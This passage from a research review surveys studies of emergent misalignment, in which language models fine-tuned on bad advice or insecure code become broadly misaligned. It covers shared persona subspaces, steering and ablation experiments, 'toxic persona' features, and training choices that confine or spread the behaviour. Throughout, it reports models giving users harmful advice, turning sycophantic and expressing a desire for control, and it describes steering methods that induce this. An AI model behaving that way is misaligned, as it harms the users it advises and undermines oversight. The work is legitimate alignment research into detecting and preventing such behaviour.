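where h̄ is the average of the residual stream over the answer's tokens. Twelve questions and 24 layers gave 288 of these difference vectors per domain. Nadaf kept the four perpendicular directions that best captured them, which span a four-dimensional subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional residual stream.

Comparing subspaces requires an extension of cosine similarity. If U_A and U_B are matrices whose columns are the four unit directions for each domain, the overlap is

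overlap = ‖U_AᵀU_B‖² / 4

The overlap score is the sum of the squared cosines between every direction in one set and every direction in the other, divided by four. It equals 1 when the subspaces coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular, and it averages 4/5,120, or 0.00078, for random subspaces. The six pairs of domains averaged 0.513, which corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.72. Medicine and code had the lowest overlap, at 0.479.

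Nadaf points out that 0.513 is 657 times the random figure, but this ratio makes the result look more striking than it is. As with single vectors, random directions are a lenient baseline because real activations cluster. Nadaf also built subspaces from contrasts in style (such as formal against casual) and in topic, which give a better idea of what to expect:

| What the two system prompts contrast | Average overlap between domains | Overlap with the persona core |
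|---|---|---|
| The writer's character | 0.513 | 1 |
| Style | 0.801 | 0.182 |
| Topic | 0.455 | 0.097 |

Even the topic subspaces overlap at almost 600 times the random baseline. This method apparently finds considerable overlap between domains for almost any contrast, and the overlap is only modestly higher for character than for topic.

For each contrast, Nadaf combined the four domains' subspaces into one eight-dimensional core. The more informative last column compares these cores. About 82% of the persona core lies outside the style core, so the persona subspace represents more than how reckless writers phrase things. The overlap of 0.182 is still far above the random figure of 0.0016, so style is part of what the subspace represents.

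### Removing the subspace and adding it

The overlaps show that the model represents a reckless writer in similar ways across four domains. To find out whether this representation affects behaviour, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while removing the subspace from its activations at layers 18, 24 and 30:

h ← h − QQᵀh

Q has at most four columns, which are the subspace's directions at that layer. Nadaf removed the subspace during training but not during testing, so the test measured what the weights had learned without access to it. In a separate test, Nadaf removed the subspace from a published misaligned model only while it was answering.

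| Condition | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace removed during fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed during fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Published misaligned model, unedited | 27.9% |
| Persona subspace removed while it answers | 17.7% |
| Random subspace removed while it answers | 28.2% |

Removal during training also worked with a dataset of reckless sports advice, where misalignment fell from 25.9% to 0.0%, and after a second pass through the financial data. Removal from the finished model eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Either a trained model has other ways to produce the behaviour, or removal at that stage is a weaker intervention.

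Nadaf also added the subspace's leading direction to the original model, which had no harmful training. A strength of 10% means the added vector is a tenth as long as a typical activation at that layer.

| Strength | Misaligned answers, persona direction | Misaligned answers, random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 15% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 19.8% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 45.4% | 0.0% |

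At least 98% of the answers were coherent throughout this range of strengths, but fewer than 5% were at a strength of 50%. The highest misalignment rate reached while answers stayed coherent is well above the fine-tuned model's 27.7%, so the direction is strong enough to account for all the misalignment that fine-tuning produced.

This seems to conflict with the results on risk-taking, where vectors built from descriptions of risk-takers changed models' self-reports but not how they played games. The difference is probably due to how closely the descriptions matched the tests. Nadaf's prompts described someone who gives harmful guidance, and many of the test questions invited guidance. In the game experiments, the vectors came from descriptions of a person's character, but the test was whether they changed a numerical choice.

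The removal experiment has a serious weakness. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model give bad financial advice in 90% of its scored answers to financial questions, but with the subspace removed the rate was 0%. Nadaf had decided in advance that this rate should fall by no more than five percentage points. Reckless financial advice may be one expression of a general recklessness, in which case removing the shared feature should remove both. Or the removal may have stopped the model from representing bad characters at all. Nadaf didn't run the test that would separate these explanations. The two rates also aren't independent, because both come from the same alignment scores.

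The random control is also weaker than it looks, because it matched the number of directions removed but not how much the model's activations vary along them. A random four-dimensional subspace contains less than a thousandth of the variation in evenly spread activations, while the persona subspace contains much more. A fairer control would have removed four directions that are unrelated to character but have as much variation as the persona directions.

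All of this comes from one model, though Nadaf cites work by Drake and Eberstadt in which the same kind of removal reduced misalignment at two other model sizes. The code results are weak even in Nadaf's own model. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced misaligned answers only 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational version, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found. Nadaf did find that the first training step favoured misaligned answers more for insecure code than for the same code with an educational framing, as expected. But that difference was only about 7% of the effect common to both, and a step on harmless chat favoured misaligned answers even more. The interventions therefore support a feature shared by domains of advice, while the main evidence that code shares it is the overlap in the original model.

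### Why filtering the weight updates did nothing

Nadaf tried the same removal on the weight updates. The model trained with an adapter on the two kinds of matrix in each layer that write to the residual stream, and at every step Nadaf removed the part of the gradient that would have made the adapter write along the persona subspace:

∇B ← (I − UUᵀ)∇B

B is the adapter's output matrix, and the columns of U are the persona directions from all three layers. Broad misalignment was 26.6% with the filter and 26.7% without it, and the model learned to give bad financial advice equally well in both cases.

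This probably has the same explanation as the difference between editing a vector and editing the activations. The filter stops the adapter from writing directly along the persona directions, but later layers can still turn the adapter's remaining output into activity along them. Only removing those directions from the activations prevents this.

Two other measurements fit this explanation. In the finished misaligned models, the part of the weight change that writes along the persona subspace makes up only 0.3% of the change's squared size, and subtracting it didn't reduce misalignment. When Nadaf reversed the filter and let the adapter write only along the persona directions, the model still gave misaligned answers 11.5% of the time. Writing directly along these directions can therefore produce some misalignment, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't depend on it. The results from filtering gradients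 and editing activations aren't exactly comparable, because the activation experiments used adapters on seven kinds of matrix and the gradient experiments used them on two.

A researcher who looked only at the weight changes might therefore miss a shared feature. Comparing single adapters, such as the nearly perpendicular B vectors for risk and insecure code, might also miss one.

### Do separately trained models agree?

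If several domains use one feature, models trained separately on those domains should change in similar ways. Nadaf compared three published models fine-tuned separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations. The shifts in their activations had a similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical directions, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. This is convincing for these three models, but none was trained on code, and all three datasets consist of people asking for advice and receiving bad answers.

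Training on financial advice also raised the log-probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones on medical questions, by 51 nats (the natural-logarithm unit) over whole answers. Medical training raised it by only 11 nats on financial questions. Both figures are hard to interpret because harmless data can also raise such measures. In another of Nadaf's experiments, a mixture of harmful data from four domains increased the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128 nats, but a harmless mixture increased it by 115. The models' actual answers differed much more clearly, with 27% misaligned after the harmful mixture and 1% after the harmless one.

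Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same three kinds of advice and looked for attention heads that contributed to misalignment in all of them. Attention heads are the parallel units within a layer that move information between tokens. For each trained model, they copied the output of one head at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved the activations at layer 23 towards misalignment. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three models.

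If the three lists were drawn at random from all 368 heads, an average of about 0.001 heads would appear on all three. The top heads all came from layers 17 to 22, just before the measurement. Even if the lists were drawn only from the 96 heads in those layers, the expected number would be about 0.01, so coincidence isn't a plausible explanation.

Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those from the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% for the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. Replacing the outputs of random heads in the same layers had little effect on the finance and sports models and reduced the medical rate to 33.5%.

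Their last experiment tests cross-domain transfer on heads. They took the outputs of the three shared heads from one model, put them into another, and measured how much of the receiving model's own effect this restored. They calculated this in the same way as normalised transfer, with the original model's heads as the baseline.

| Heads from | Into medical | Into finance | Into sports |
|---|---|---|---|
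| Medical | 100% | 59% | 83% |
| Finance | 110% | 100% | 104% |
| Sports | 119% | 98% | 100% |

The models' heads are largely interchangeable, although the medical model's heads work less well in the other models. The test used only nine prompts and measured the models' preference between two fixed answers, both written by the medical model. It doesn't show that swapped heads would produce the same misbehaviour in free conversation.

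Arturi and colleagues compared the weight changes themselves. In *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour*, they found relatively high cosine similarities between the changes from different harmful datasets, along with overlapping low-dimensional subspaces. This stands out against the average of 0.014 that Kawamoto and colleagues found between different image tasks, although harmful datasets may simply resemble one another more than image tasks do. Arturi and colleagues also blended pairs of misaligned models:

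θ(t) = (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B

Here θ_A and θ_B are the two models' weights, and t runs from 0 to 1. The blends remained coherent and broadly misaligned. A second version of the work adds a similar result for the models' internal features.

The blends are weaker evidence than the similarities. If misbehaviour increases in proportion to each weight change, a half-and-half blend of changes A and B produces the average of their effects, whether or not they share a direction. Blending can distinguish shared from separate mechanisms only if the response is nonlinear, for instance if half of each change would be too weak on its own to produce any misbehaviour.

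Narrow fine-tuning also changes activations in similar ways inside and outside the training domain. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared the activation shifts on training prompts with those on unrelated evaluation prompts and found moderate to high overlap between their subspaces. This overlap would be expected if the model applied one learned change to both sets of prompts, but a constant shift with no particular meaning would also produce it.

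### Features that several domains activate

A sparse autoencoder lets researchers search for shared features without first deciding what those features represent. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one to study GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned the model on insecure code and on advice in eight other domains, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Each advice domain had 6,000 questions, with separate sets of correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. All of the insecure-code and wrong-answer datasets produced broad misalignment, and none of the correct-answer datasets did.

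Their autoencoder divided the activations at GPT-4o's middle layer into 2.1 million features. The researchers ran 44 prompts through the models before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most. They added each of these to the original model and selected the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. Subtracting these features made misaligned models behave better.

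The most effective feature responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Its activity rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one, and this held for the models trained on code too. When 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was already more active, although the models gave no misaligned answers in the standard test.

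This method could have favoured shared features, because the initial ranking averaged the increases over nine misaligned models. But the researchers report that a single misaligned model was enough to find the most important features. A bigger concern is that GPT-4o wrote all the bad advice, so the datasets might share traits of how a model writes when asked to be wrong.

A reinforcement-learning experiment partly addresses this. The researchers trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by rewarding its own incorrect answers in four domains. This still led to broad misalignment in many cases, so the behaviour doesn't depend on wrong text supplied by another model. But the researchers measured the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, so it's unclear whether o3-mini uses a similar feature.

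Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Their comparison is better controlled because they compared each harmful fine-tune with a harmless one in the same domain (medicine, law or computer security), which excludes features that only respond to the subject matter. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to misalignment. Among the rest, features for jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safety training), sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active in all four models, while features for refusal and the assistant's identity became less active.

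About 20% of the selected features could cause misalignment when added to an aligned model, while random features from the same list of changed features almost never did. The strongest selected feature, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% for the most effective fine-tune. Subtracting one feature from Gemma 2 9B brought misalignment close to 1% in the medical, legal and security models, which is direct evidence that the three domains rely on something in common. But subtracting the features that were best at causing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to suppress it across domains, so a feature that can cause the behaviour isn't necessarily the one that fine-tuning used.

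Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. The subject matter alone is therefore not enough to reliably cause misalignment, which adds to the concern that these datasets share a format or writing style as well as harmful content.

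Chen and colleagues started from named traits, building persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up information). For each trait, they prompted a model to show it and then its opposite, and subtracted the average activations. They then fine-tuned models on narrow datasets, including one of mistaken answers to maths problems. The maths data made the model more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination. Across datasets, changes in each trait correlated strongly with how far the activations had moved along the corresponding vector. One vector could therefore track the effects of training in several domains, although the correlation doesn't show that movement along the vector caused those effects.

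Chen and colleagues also tried adding the undesirable vector during training, so that the model had less need to learn the trait itself. This limited the change in personality, with little or no loss on a general knowledge test. In a preliminary check with correct medical answers, adding the evil vector didn't stop the model from learning the material. Medical mistakes fell from 12% to 4% with or without it. Nadaf's removal did not preserve the narrow task in this way, but doing so was harder because the task itself was to give bad advice. Nadaf notes that when Chen and colleagues instead penalised movement along a trait's vector, the model learned the trait through other directions. Even a feature shared across domains may therefore not be tied to a single direction.

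Nadaf found the subspace in a finished chat model, so it could have formed during pretraining or during the later training that made the model an assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* extracted vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. They had a cosine of about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining, yet they already steered the finished chat model. Evil reached its full effect early, while humour had barely appeared by the end. Something like Nadaf's subspace could therefore form during pretraining, but these experiments didn't involve harmful fine-tuning, so they don't show that emergent misalignment uses the same vectors.

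### Shared and domain-specific parts

Two domains can share part of a direction. If one shared axis accounts for the same fraction of each vector's squared length, and the vectors are otherwise unrelated, their cosine equals that fraction. By this measure, the cosine of 0.77 between the medical and financial advice vectors in Olmo means that 77% of each vector's squared length is shared. Some of the remaining 23% may have nothing to do with the domain, because two training runs on the same domain wouldn't produce identical vectors either.

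An informal forum analysis compared six steering vectors from misaligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, including two for bad medical advice from separate research groups. Those two had a cosine similarity of 0.85, so they were not identical even though the behaviour was the same. The cosine similarity between the finance and sports vectors was not much lower, at 0.75.

In this analysis, a shared component accounts for an estimated 60% to 80% of the similarity among the six vectors, and specific domains account for the rest. This estimate is only suggestive. The same analysis found no common core, because the medical vectors pointed slightly away from those of models trained on profanity and malicious answers. A shared component of 60% to 80% might therefore describe the groups of similar vectors, but it can't describe pairs that point away from each other. Each vector also came from a single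 training run, and the layers varied. The profanity and malicious vectors were 57% to 64% effective on the models trained on bad advice, while the bad-advice vectors were only 12% to 15% effective on the profanity and malicious models.

OpenAI's results fit a mixture of features better than a single shared one. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature was active in every misaligned model, but each dataset activated its own combination of the ten features. Obviously wrong advice activated features for sarcasm, and subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. The code models had the most distinctive combination and the most distinctive behaviour. They were more likely to express a desire for control, while the advice models were more likely to give users harmful advice. Adding the toxic persona feature alone led to more illegal recommendations but no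 more factual errors, so it couldn't account for everything the advice models did.

Differences of this kind are easy to miss in a single misalignment score. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They found that models with similar overall misalignment rates could behave very differently. So two domains that both produce 30% misalignment don't necessarily share a feature.

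OpenAI's attempts to repair a misaligned model also suggest that a fine-tuned behaviour has one part shared across domains and another specific to its domain. The researchers took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on correct health advice. After just 35 steps, misaligned answers fell to 0.5%. Since the repair data came from a different domain, it presumably acted on something the domains share. But by the end of training, the model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than one repaired with secure code, as we would expect if part of the original behaviour were specific to code.

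In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of harmful and corrective training, and found that the apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. Nadaf replies that the length difference was in safe answers that Rao and colleagues had generated themselves, not in the datasets from earlier studies. If so, their result doesn't overturn OpenAI's, but a repair experiment still needs corrective answers of matched length.

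Code is the main exception to a single shared direction. In addition to the near-zero cosine between medical advice and insecure code, Li and colleagues found a cosine of only 0.18 between financial advice and insecure code. Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music have much less in common than medicine and finance, but their directions had a cosine of 0.80 in a Qwen model when both datasets were conversational. When the researchers rewrote the medical data as code, the resulting direction had a cosine of 0.46 with the original medical direction. The format of the training data may therefore matter as much as its subject.

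They also removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing its own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction increased them to 15.28%. Removing a direction unrelated to the medical model's behaviour should have had little effect. The insecure-code direction may suppress misaligned answers in the medical model, or removing it may have disrupted the model's normal safeguards. Removing a random direction as well would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

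These results are compatible with Nadaf's overlap of 0.479 between medicine and code, because Nadaf measured how the original model represents a reckless writer in each domain, whereas Li and colleagues measured what fine-tuning had changed. A model could have a feature that covers both domains and still learn to write insecure code mostly by other means.

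## What decides whether a fine-tuned behaviour stays in its domain?

A model that already has a general feature for reckless advice could use it when fine-tuned on bad medical advice, or it could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, which is all the dataset requires. The outcome depends on what the training penalises, which layers it changes, how many weights it can adjust and what the model has to do in the examples.

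### Penalising changes in other domains

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that a model can learn misalignment confined to its training domain, but rarely does so without help. An earlier forum post from the same project, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, reports that after ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a 48-layer chat model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

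Mixing in good advice on other subjects worked poorly as a way to confine the bad advice to medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. With twelve good examples for every bad one, the general misalignment disappeared, but so did most of the intended behaviour: less than 5% of medical answers were bad.

The researchers had more success with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

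KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

Here p and q are two models' probabilities for the next token, and the sum runs over every possible token x. The divergence is zero when the models agree exactly. If one model gives "yes" 90% and "no" 10%, and the other gives each 50%, it is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Training then minimises

loss = prediction error on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence on other domains

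The divergence measures how much the fine-tuned model differs from the original, and λ sets its weight. To get text from other domains, the researchers had GPT-4o turn each medical example into a structurally similar one about another subject, such as finance, with a correct and an incorrect answer. The model is therefore penalised if it becomes reckless about finance too, but not if it becomes reckless only about medicine.

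With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. Some models trained with too small a λ also seemed narrow, but they became broadly misaligned when their learned weights were scaled up. They had learned the general direction too weakly for it to affect their answers. A transfer test run at a single strength could therefore make a weak shared feature look local.

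In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways of preventing unwanted generalisation and reached a similar conclusion. Adding examples of good behaviour to the training data wasn't enough, and a simple KL penalty on those examples did better than more sophisticated methods. All the methods involved some trade-off between alignment and learning the intended skill.

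### Why the general solution wins

To find out why ordinary training produces the general solution, Soligo and Turner's group trained narrow and general versions of a steering vector, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter, all at layer 24. They rescaled each version to a range of sizes and measured its loss on the medical training data. The general version reached a lower loss in every case, usually with a smaller change to the model.

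They also tested how well each solution survives damage, by mixing in noise:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

Here x is the learned vector or matrix, y is random noise perpendicular to it, and ε sets how much of x the noise replaces. The narrow solutions got worse faster. When the researchers took a narrow model, dropped the KL penalty and continued training on the same medical data, it became generally misaligned.

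Oddly, a model that is bad at everything fits bad medical advice better than one that specialises in it. One of the researchers suggested in the comments on the post that this is because a narrow model needs an internal check for whether the question is medical, and the training loss heavily penalises a failed check. Suppose the general model gives each expected token a probability of 50%, for an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69. The narrow model gives 60% on nine examples out of ten, but only 0.1% on the tenth, where its check fails. Its average loss is 0.9 × 0.51 + 0.1 × 6.91, or 1.15, even though it did better on most of the examples.

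A commenter objected that models easily recognise medical questions, so the check shouldn't fail often. The researchers hadn't yet tested the explanation. Another commenter pointed out that GPT-4o had written all the data under a common system prompt asking for subtle misalignment. They suggested that a short instruction like that may be easier for a model to learn than a conditional rule. If so, the preference for the general solution partly reflects how the researchers made the data.

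The measurements don't depend on either explanation. Soligo and colleagues also report that the general direction has more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text, which fits the idea that the direction was already useful to the model before fine-tuning.

### Measuring spread separately from learning

If a fine-tuned behaviour rarely appears outside its training domain, it may be specific to that domain, or the model may have learned it only weakly. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish these cases in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters many times, varying the learning rate and other settings so that the models learned the behaviour thoroughly in some runs and hardly at all in others. For each run, they compared how often the model showed the behaviour in the training domain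 and in other domains.

The relationship between the two rates is close to a straight line after a probit transform:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the curve's area below it. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. This stretches the ends of the scale, so an increase from 1% to 2% is a bigger change than one from 50% to 51%. The slope β is the increase in other domains for each unit of increase in the training domain, both measured on this scale.

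For bad medical advice spreading to do-it-yourself (DIY) advice, the slope was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers of each model and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Suppose further training raises the rate of bad medical advice from 50% to 84%, which is one unit on the transformed scale, and the rate of bad DIY advice starts at 30% (−0.52). The DIY rate would rise to 54% (0.11) with a slope of 0.63 and to 44% (−0.15) with a slope of 0.37.

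When training could change every layer, a single line fitted to all five models explained at least 90% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.9) in each of 14 pairs of domains. Ten pairs involved unsafe advice and four involved sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). The high R² is not very surprising, because learning rates that produce anything from no learning to complete learning will make almost any two related rates of behaviour rise together. It is more interesting that models from different families share a line, including Falcon Mamba, which isn't a transformer.

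The five models don't fit the same line perfectly. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice, and the predicted rates were typically off by about 10 percentage points. In OLMo-3-7B, unsafe sports advice spread to medicine with a slope of only 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 in the other models.

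Changing most of the usual training settings moved a model along the line without changing the line's slope much. In Qwen2.5-14B, the slopes changed by at most 0.13 when the adapter's rank went from 1 to 256, when full fine-tuning replaced the adapter, or when the weight decay changed. Lowering the learning rate therefore reduces spread mostly by making the model learn less.

### Early and late layers

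Choosing which layers to train did change the slope for unsafe advice. The slope was lower when only the last three layers were trained than when only the first three were, in all ten pairs of domains and in 48 of 50 comparisons within individual models. Training only early layers could produce more spread across domains than training the whole model. In OLMo, the slope from medical advice to extreme sports was 1.15 for the first three layers, 0.82 for all layers and 0.69 for the last three.

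A lower slope doesn't guarantee less spread, because the lines may start at different heights. So Mukherjee and colleagues also compared early-layer and late-layer runs that had reached nearly the same rate in the training domain. Across all 1,450 comparisons, the late-layer models misbehaved less in other domains, but only by a median of 2 points. Many of those runs had learned very little, however. Where both models gave unsafe answers at least half the time in the training domain, the median difference was 28 points. Restricting training to late layers therefore reduces spread mainly when the model has learned the behaviour well.

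Sycophancy was an exception. It appeared in new domains about as often as in the training domain, whichever layers the researchers trained. Unsafe advice depends on some facts about the subject, but agreeing with the user is much the same whether the subject is law or sport. The model may therefore have no separate version of sycophancy for each domain.

The depth effect also appeared when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on a task unrelated to misbehaviour, answering questions about Wikipedia passages. Early layers again gave steeper slopes than late ones in tests on other kinds of text and other languages.

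Steering didn't reproduce the effect. Mukherjee and colleagues took a vector for unsafe advice from a misaligned copy of Qwen2.5-14B and added it to the original model at different layers and strengths. The vector had the most effect in the middle layers and little in early or late ones, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. The slopes were noisy where the vector had little effect, so the test could have missed a modest trend.

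They leave the reason open. One possibility is that a trained layer can respond to its input, while a steering vector is the same for every prompt. By the last few layers, the residual stream probably contains a clear signal that the question is medical, and new weights there can use it. Whatever the reason, a vector's effect at one layer poorly predicts how far a behaviour would spread if that layer were fine-tuned.

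All the unsafe data in this study was bad advice, and all the test prompts were requests for advice. The study also used a fairly broad definition of unsafe advice, which flagged 25.4% of the 547,156 answers, while the stricter criterion from the original work on emergent misalignment flagged 4.3%. The depth effect appeared under both criteria, but it is milder than behaviour such as a chatbot praising dictators, because it mostly involves bad advice spreading to other kinds of advice.

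### Adapters and full fine-tuning

How much fine-tuning can change a model seems to affect whether the behaviour stays in its domain when the training data is insecure code, but not when it is bad advice. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same data with rank-32 adapters and with full fine-tuning, then asked eight general questions unrelated to code. The table gives the share of misaligned answers from the chat version of the model.

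| Training data | Adapters | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Secure code | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The code figures combine four training runs for each method, and the medical figures come from one. The gap was similar in a fifth pair of code runs, but in one of the four, the adapter produced no more misalignment than secure code did. The gap also remained when Drake and Eberstadt trained both versions with the same software and learning rate.

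A model trained on code often answers general questions in code, which could hide its misalignment. To check this, researchers prompted a fully fine-tuned coding version of Qwen to reason before answering. The share of answers in prose rose from 26% to about 90%, but at most 1.8% of those answers were misaligned.

Among adapters, misalignment spread less at higher ranks. The share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, while the model's tendency to write insecure code rose somewhat unevenly. Each figure comes from one run, and the rank-64 adapters also fitted the training data better than the rank-1 adapters, so the amount of learning might have contributed to the trend as well as the rank. Better fit can't explain why misalignment didn't spread under full fine-tuning, which ended with a higher training loss than the adapters.

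In Drake and Eberstadt's explanation, a model can learn to write insecure code in two ways. It can learn a task-specific mechanism, or it can use an existing representation of a bad character, which makes insecure code more likely. A small adapter has little capacity for a task-specific mechanism, so training relies on the existing representation. Bad medical advice is already closer to general misbehaviour, so even full fine-tuning relies on that representation.

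This would reconcile their results with those of Mukherjee and colleagues, who found that rank hardly mattered but used only unsafe advice. It also resembles the account from Soligo's group, in which the general solution is more efficient. Drake and Eberstadt add that a model with enough capacity may not need that efficiency.

They tested the idea by shifting the model's activations along the misalignment direction and measuring the change in training loss. Before fine-tuning, a shift towards misalignment lowered the loss on insecure code, with a slope of -0.52. But the slope for secure code was -0.37, so most of the effect was unrelated to insecurity. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, the slope was close to zero, as expected if the shortcut no longer helped the model fit the data.

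They then measured the slope in four fully fine-tuned models, and it put the datasets in the right order:

| Training data | Size of the loss slope | Misaligned answers | Harmfulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% | 38 |
| Extreme sports | 0.106 | 6.4% | 66 |
| Risky finance | 0.130 | 13.9% | 53 |
| Bad medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% | 48 |

The ratings show that openly harmful data doesn't necessarily spread most. But a random ranking of four datasets would be correct one time in 24, so the match is only suggestive evidence. Drake and Eberstadt's direct measure of how close each dataset is to general misbehaviour was also weak.

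The difference between methods may be specific to this model. In the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, adapters trained on insecure code produced little broad misalignment at any rank. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code does cause broad misalignment, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its fine-tuning service updates all the weights.

### How much of the direction do the datasets share?

Drake and Eberstadt also extracted a misalignment direction for each dataset and compared the directions before and after whitening.

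| Directions compared | Cosine before whitening | Cosine after whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code in the base model and in the chat model | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Risky finance and extreme sports | 0.57 | 0.04 |

Much of the apparent similarity therefore came from the general clustering of activations. After whitening, insecure code and bad medical advice were the most similar pair of datasets, at 0.27, and the other five pairs ranged from 0.03 to 0.12. All six values were above the level for a direction unrelated to misalignment.

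Unlike most studies of this kind, this one also reports the similarity between directions for the same behaviour. Directions from separate training runs on insecure code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so 0.27 is far below what a single common direction would give. But changing the starting model from base to chat reduced similarity almost as much as changing the dataset from code to medicine, so a low cosine can come from either change.

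Removing the medical model's own direction from its activations cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, while removing the code direction didn't reduce them. This suggests that whatever the two directions share doesn't drive the medical model's misbehaviour.

One reason for caution is that all four directions came from answers to the same eight questions. When the researchers built directions from the training texts instead, the whitened cosines between these and the main misalignment direction were only -0.05 to 0.14, and none of the new directions caused more misalignment than a random one.

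### When steering away makes things worse

If a shared direction causes the spread, pushing the model away from it during training ought to help. Drake and Eberstadt tried this by subtracting the misalignment direction from the activations during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The result was more misalignment:

| Model | No steering | Steering away | Steering in a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
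| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5% to 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

Misalignment rose in all three training runs at each size, probably because training still rewards bad advice and so shifts the weights further towards misalignment to offset the subtracted vector. Chen and colleagues do the reverse, adding the undesirable vector during training.

When Drake and Eberstadt projected the direction out of the activations while training adapters on insecure code, misaligned answers in prose fell to 2.0%, compared with 5.1% when they projected out a random direction. They conclude that removing the direction works when it is a shortcut, as with code, and backfires when it is part of the solution, as with openly bad advice.

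But the two experiments differ in training method and intervention as well as data. One used full fine-tuning and subtracted a fixed amount, which the weights can offset by adding it back. The other used adapters and a projection, which removes the whole component however large it becomes. Nadaf's removal of the persona subspace was also a projection, and it worked on openly bad financial advice. So the kind of intervention may matter more than the kind of data. Combining the projection with full fine-tuning on bad medical advice would help to settle this.

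### Changing the subject or changing the task

The studies so far mostly change the subject of the questions. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, varied the subject and the task separately. They combined each of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with each of four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising), fine-tuned a model on harmful examples from each of the 12 combinations, and tested it on all 12.

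Misalignment spread more easily across domains than across tasks. For instance, a model trained on harmful medical tutoring tended to be misaligned more often when tutoring in other subjects than when writing criticism or summaries. This held for the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The training task also affected the overall rate of misalignment more than the training domain did. In OLMo-3-7B, the average rate over all 12 tests was between 45.5% and 47.9% whichever domain the training data came from, but it ranged from 24.2% for models trained on summaries to 62.7% for those trained on tutoring.

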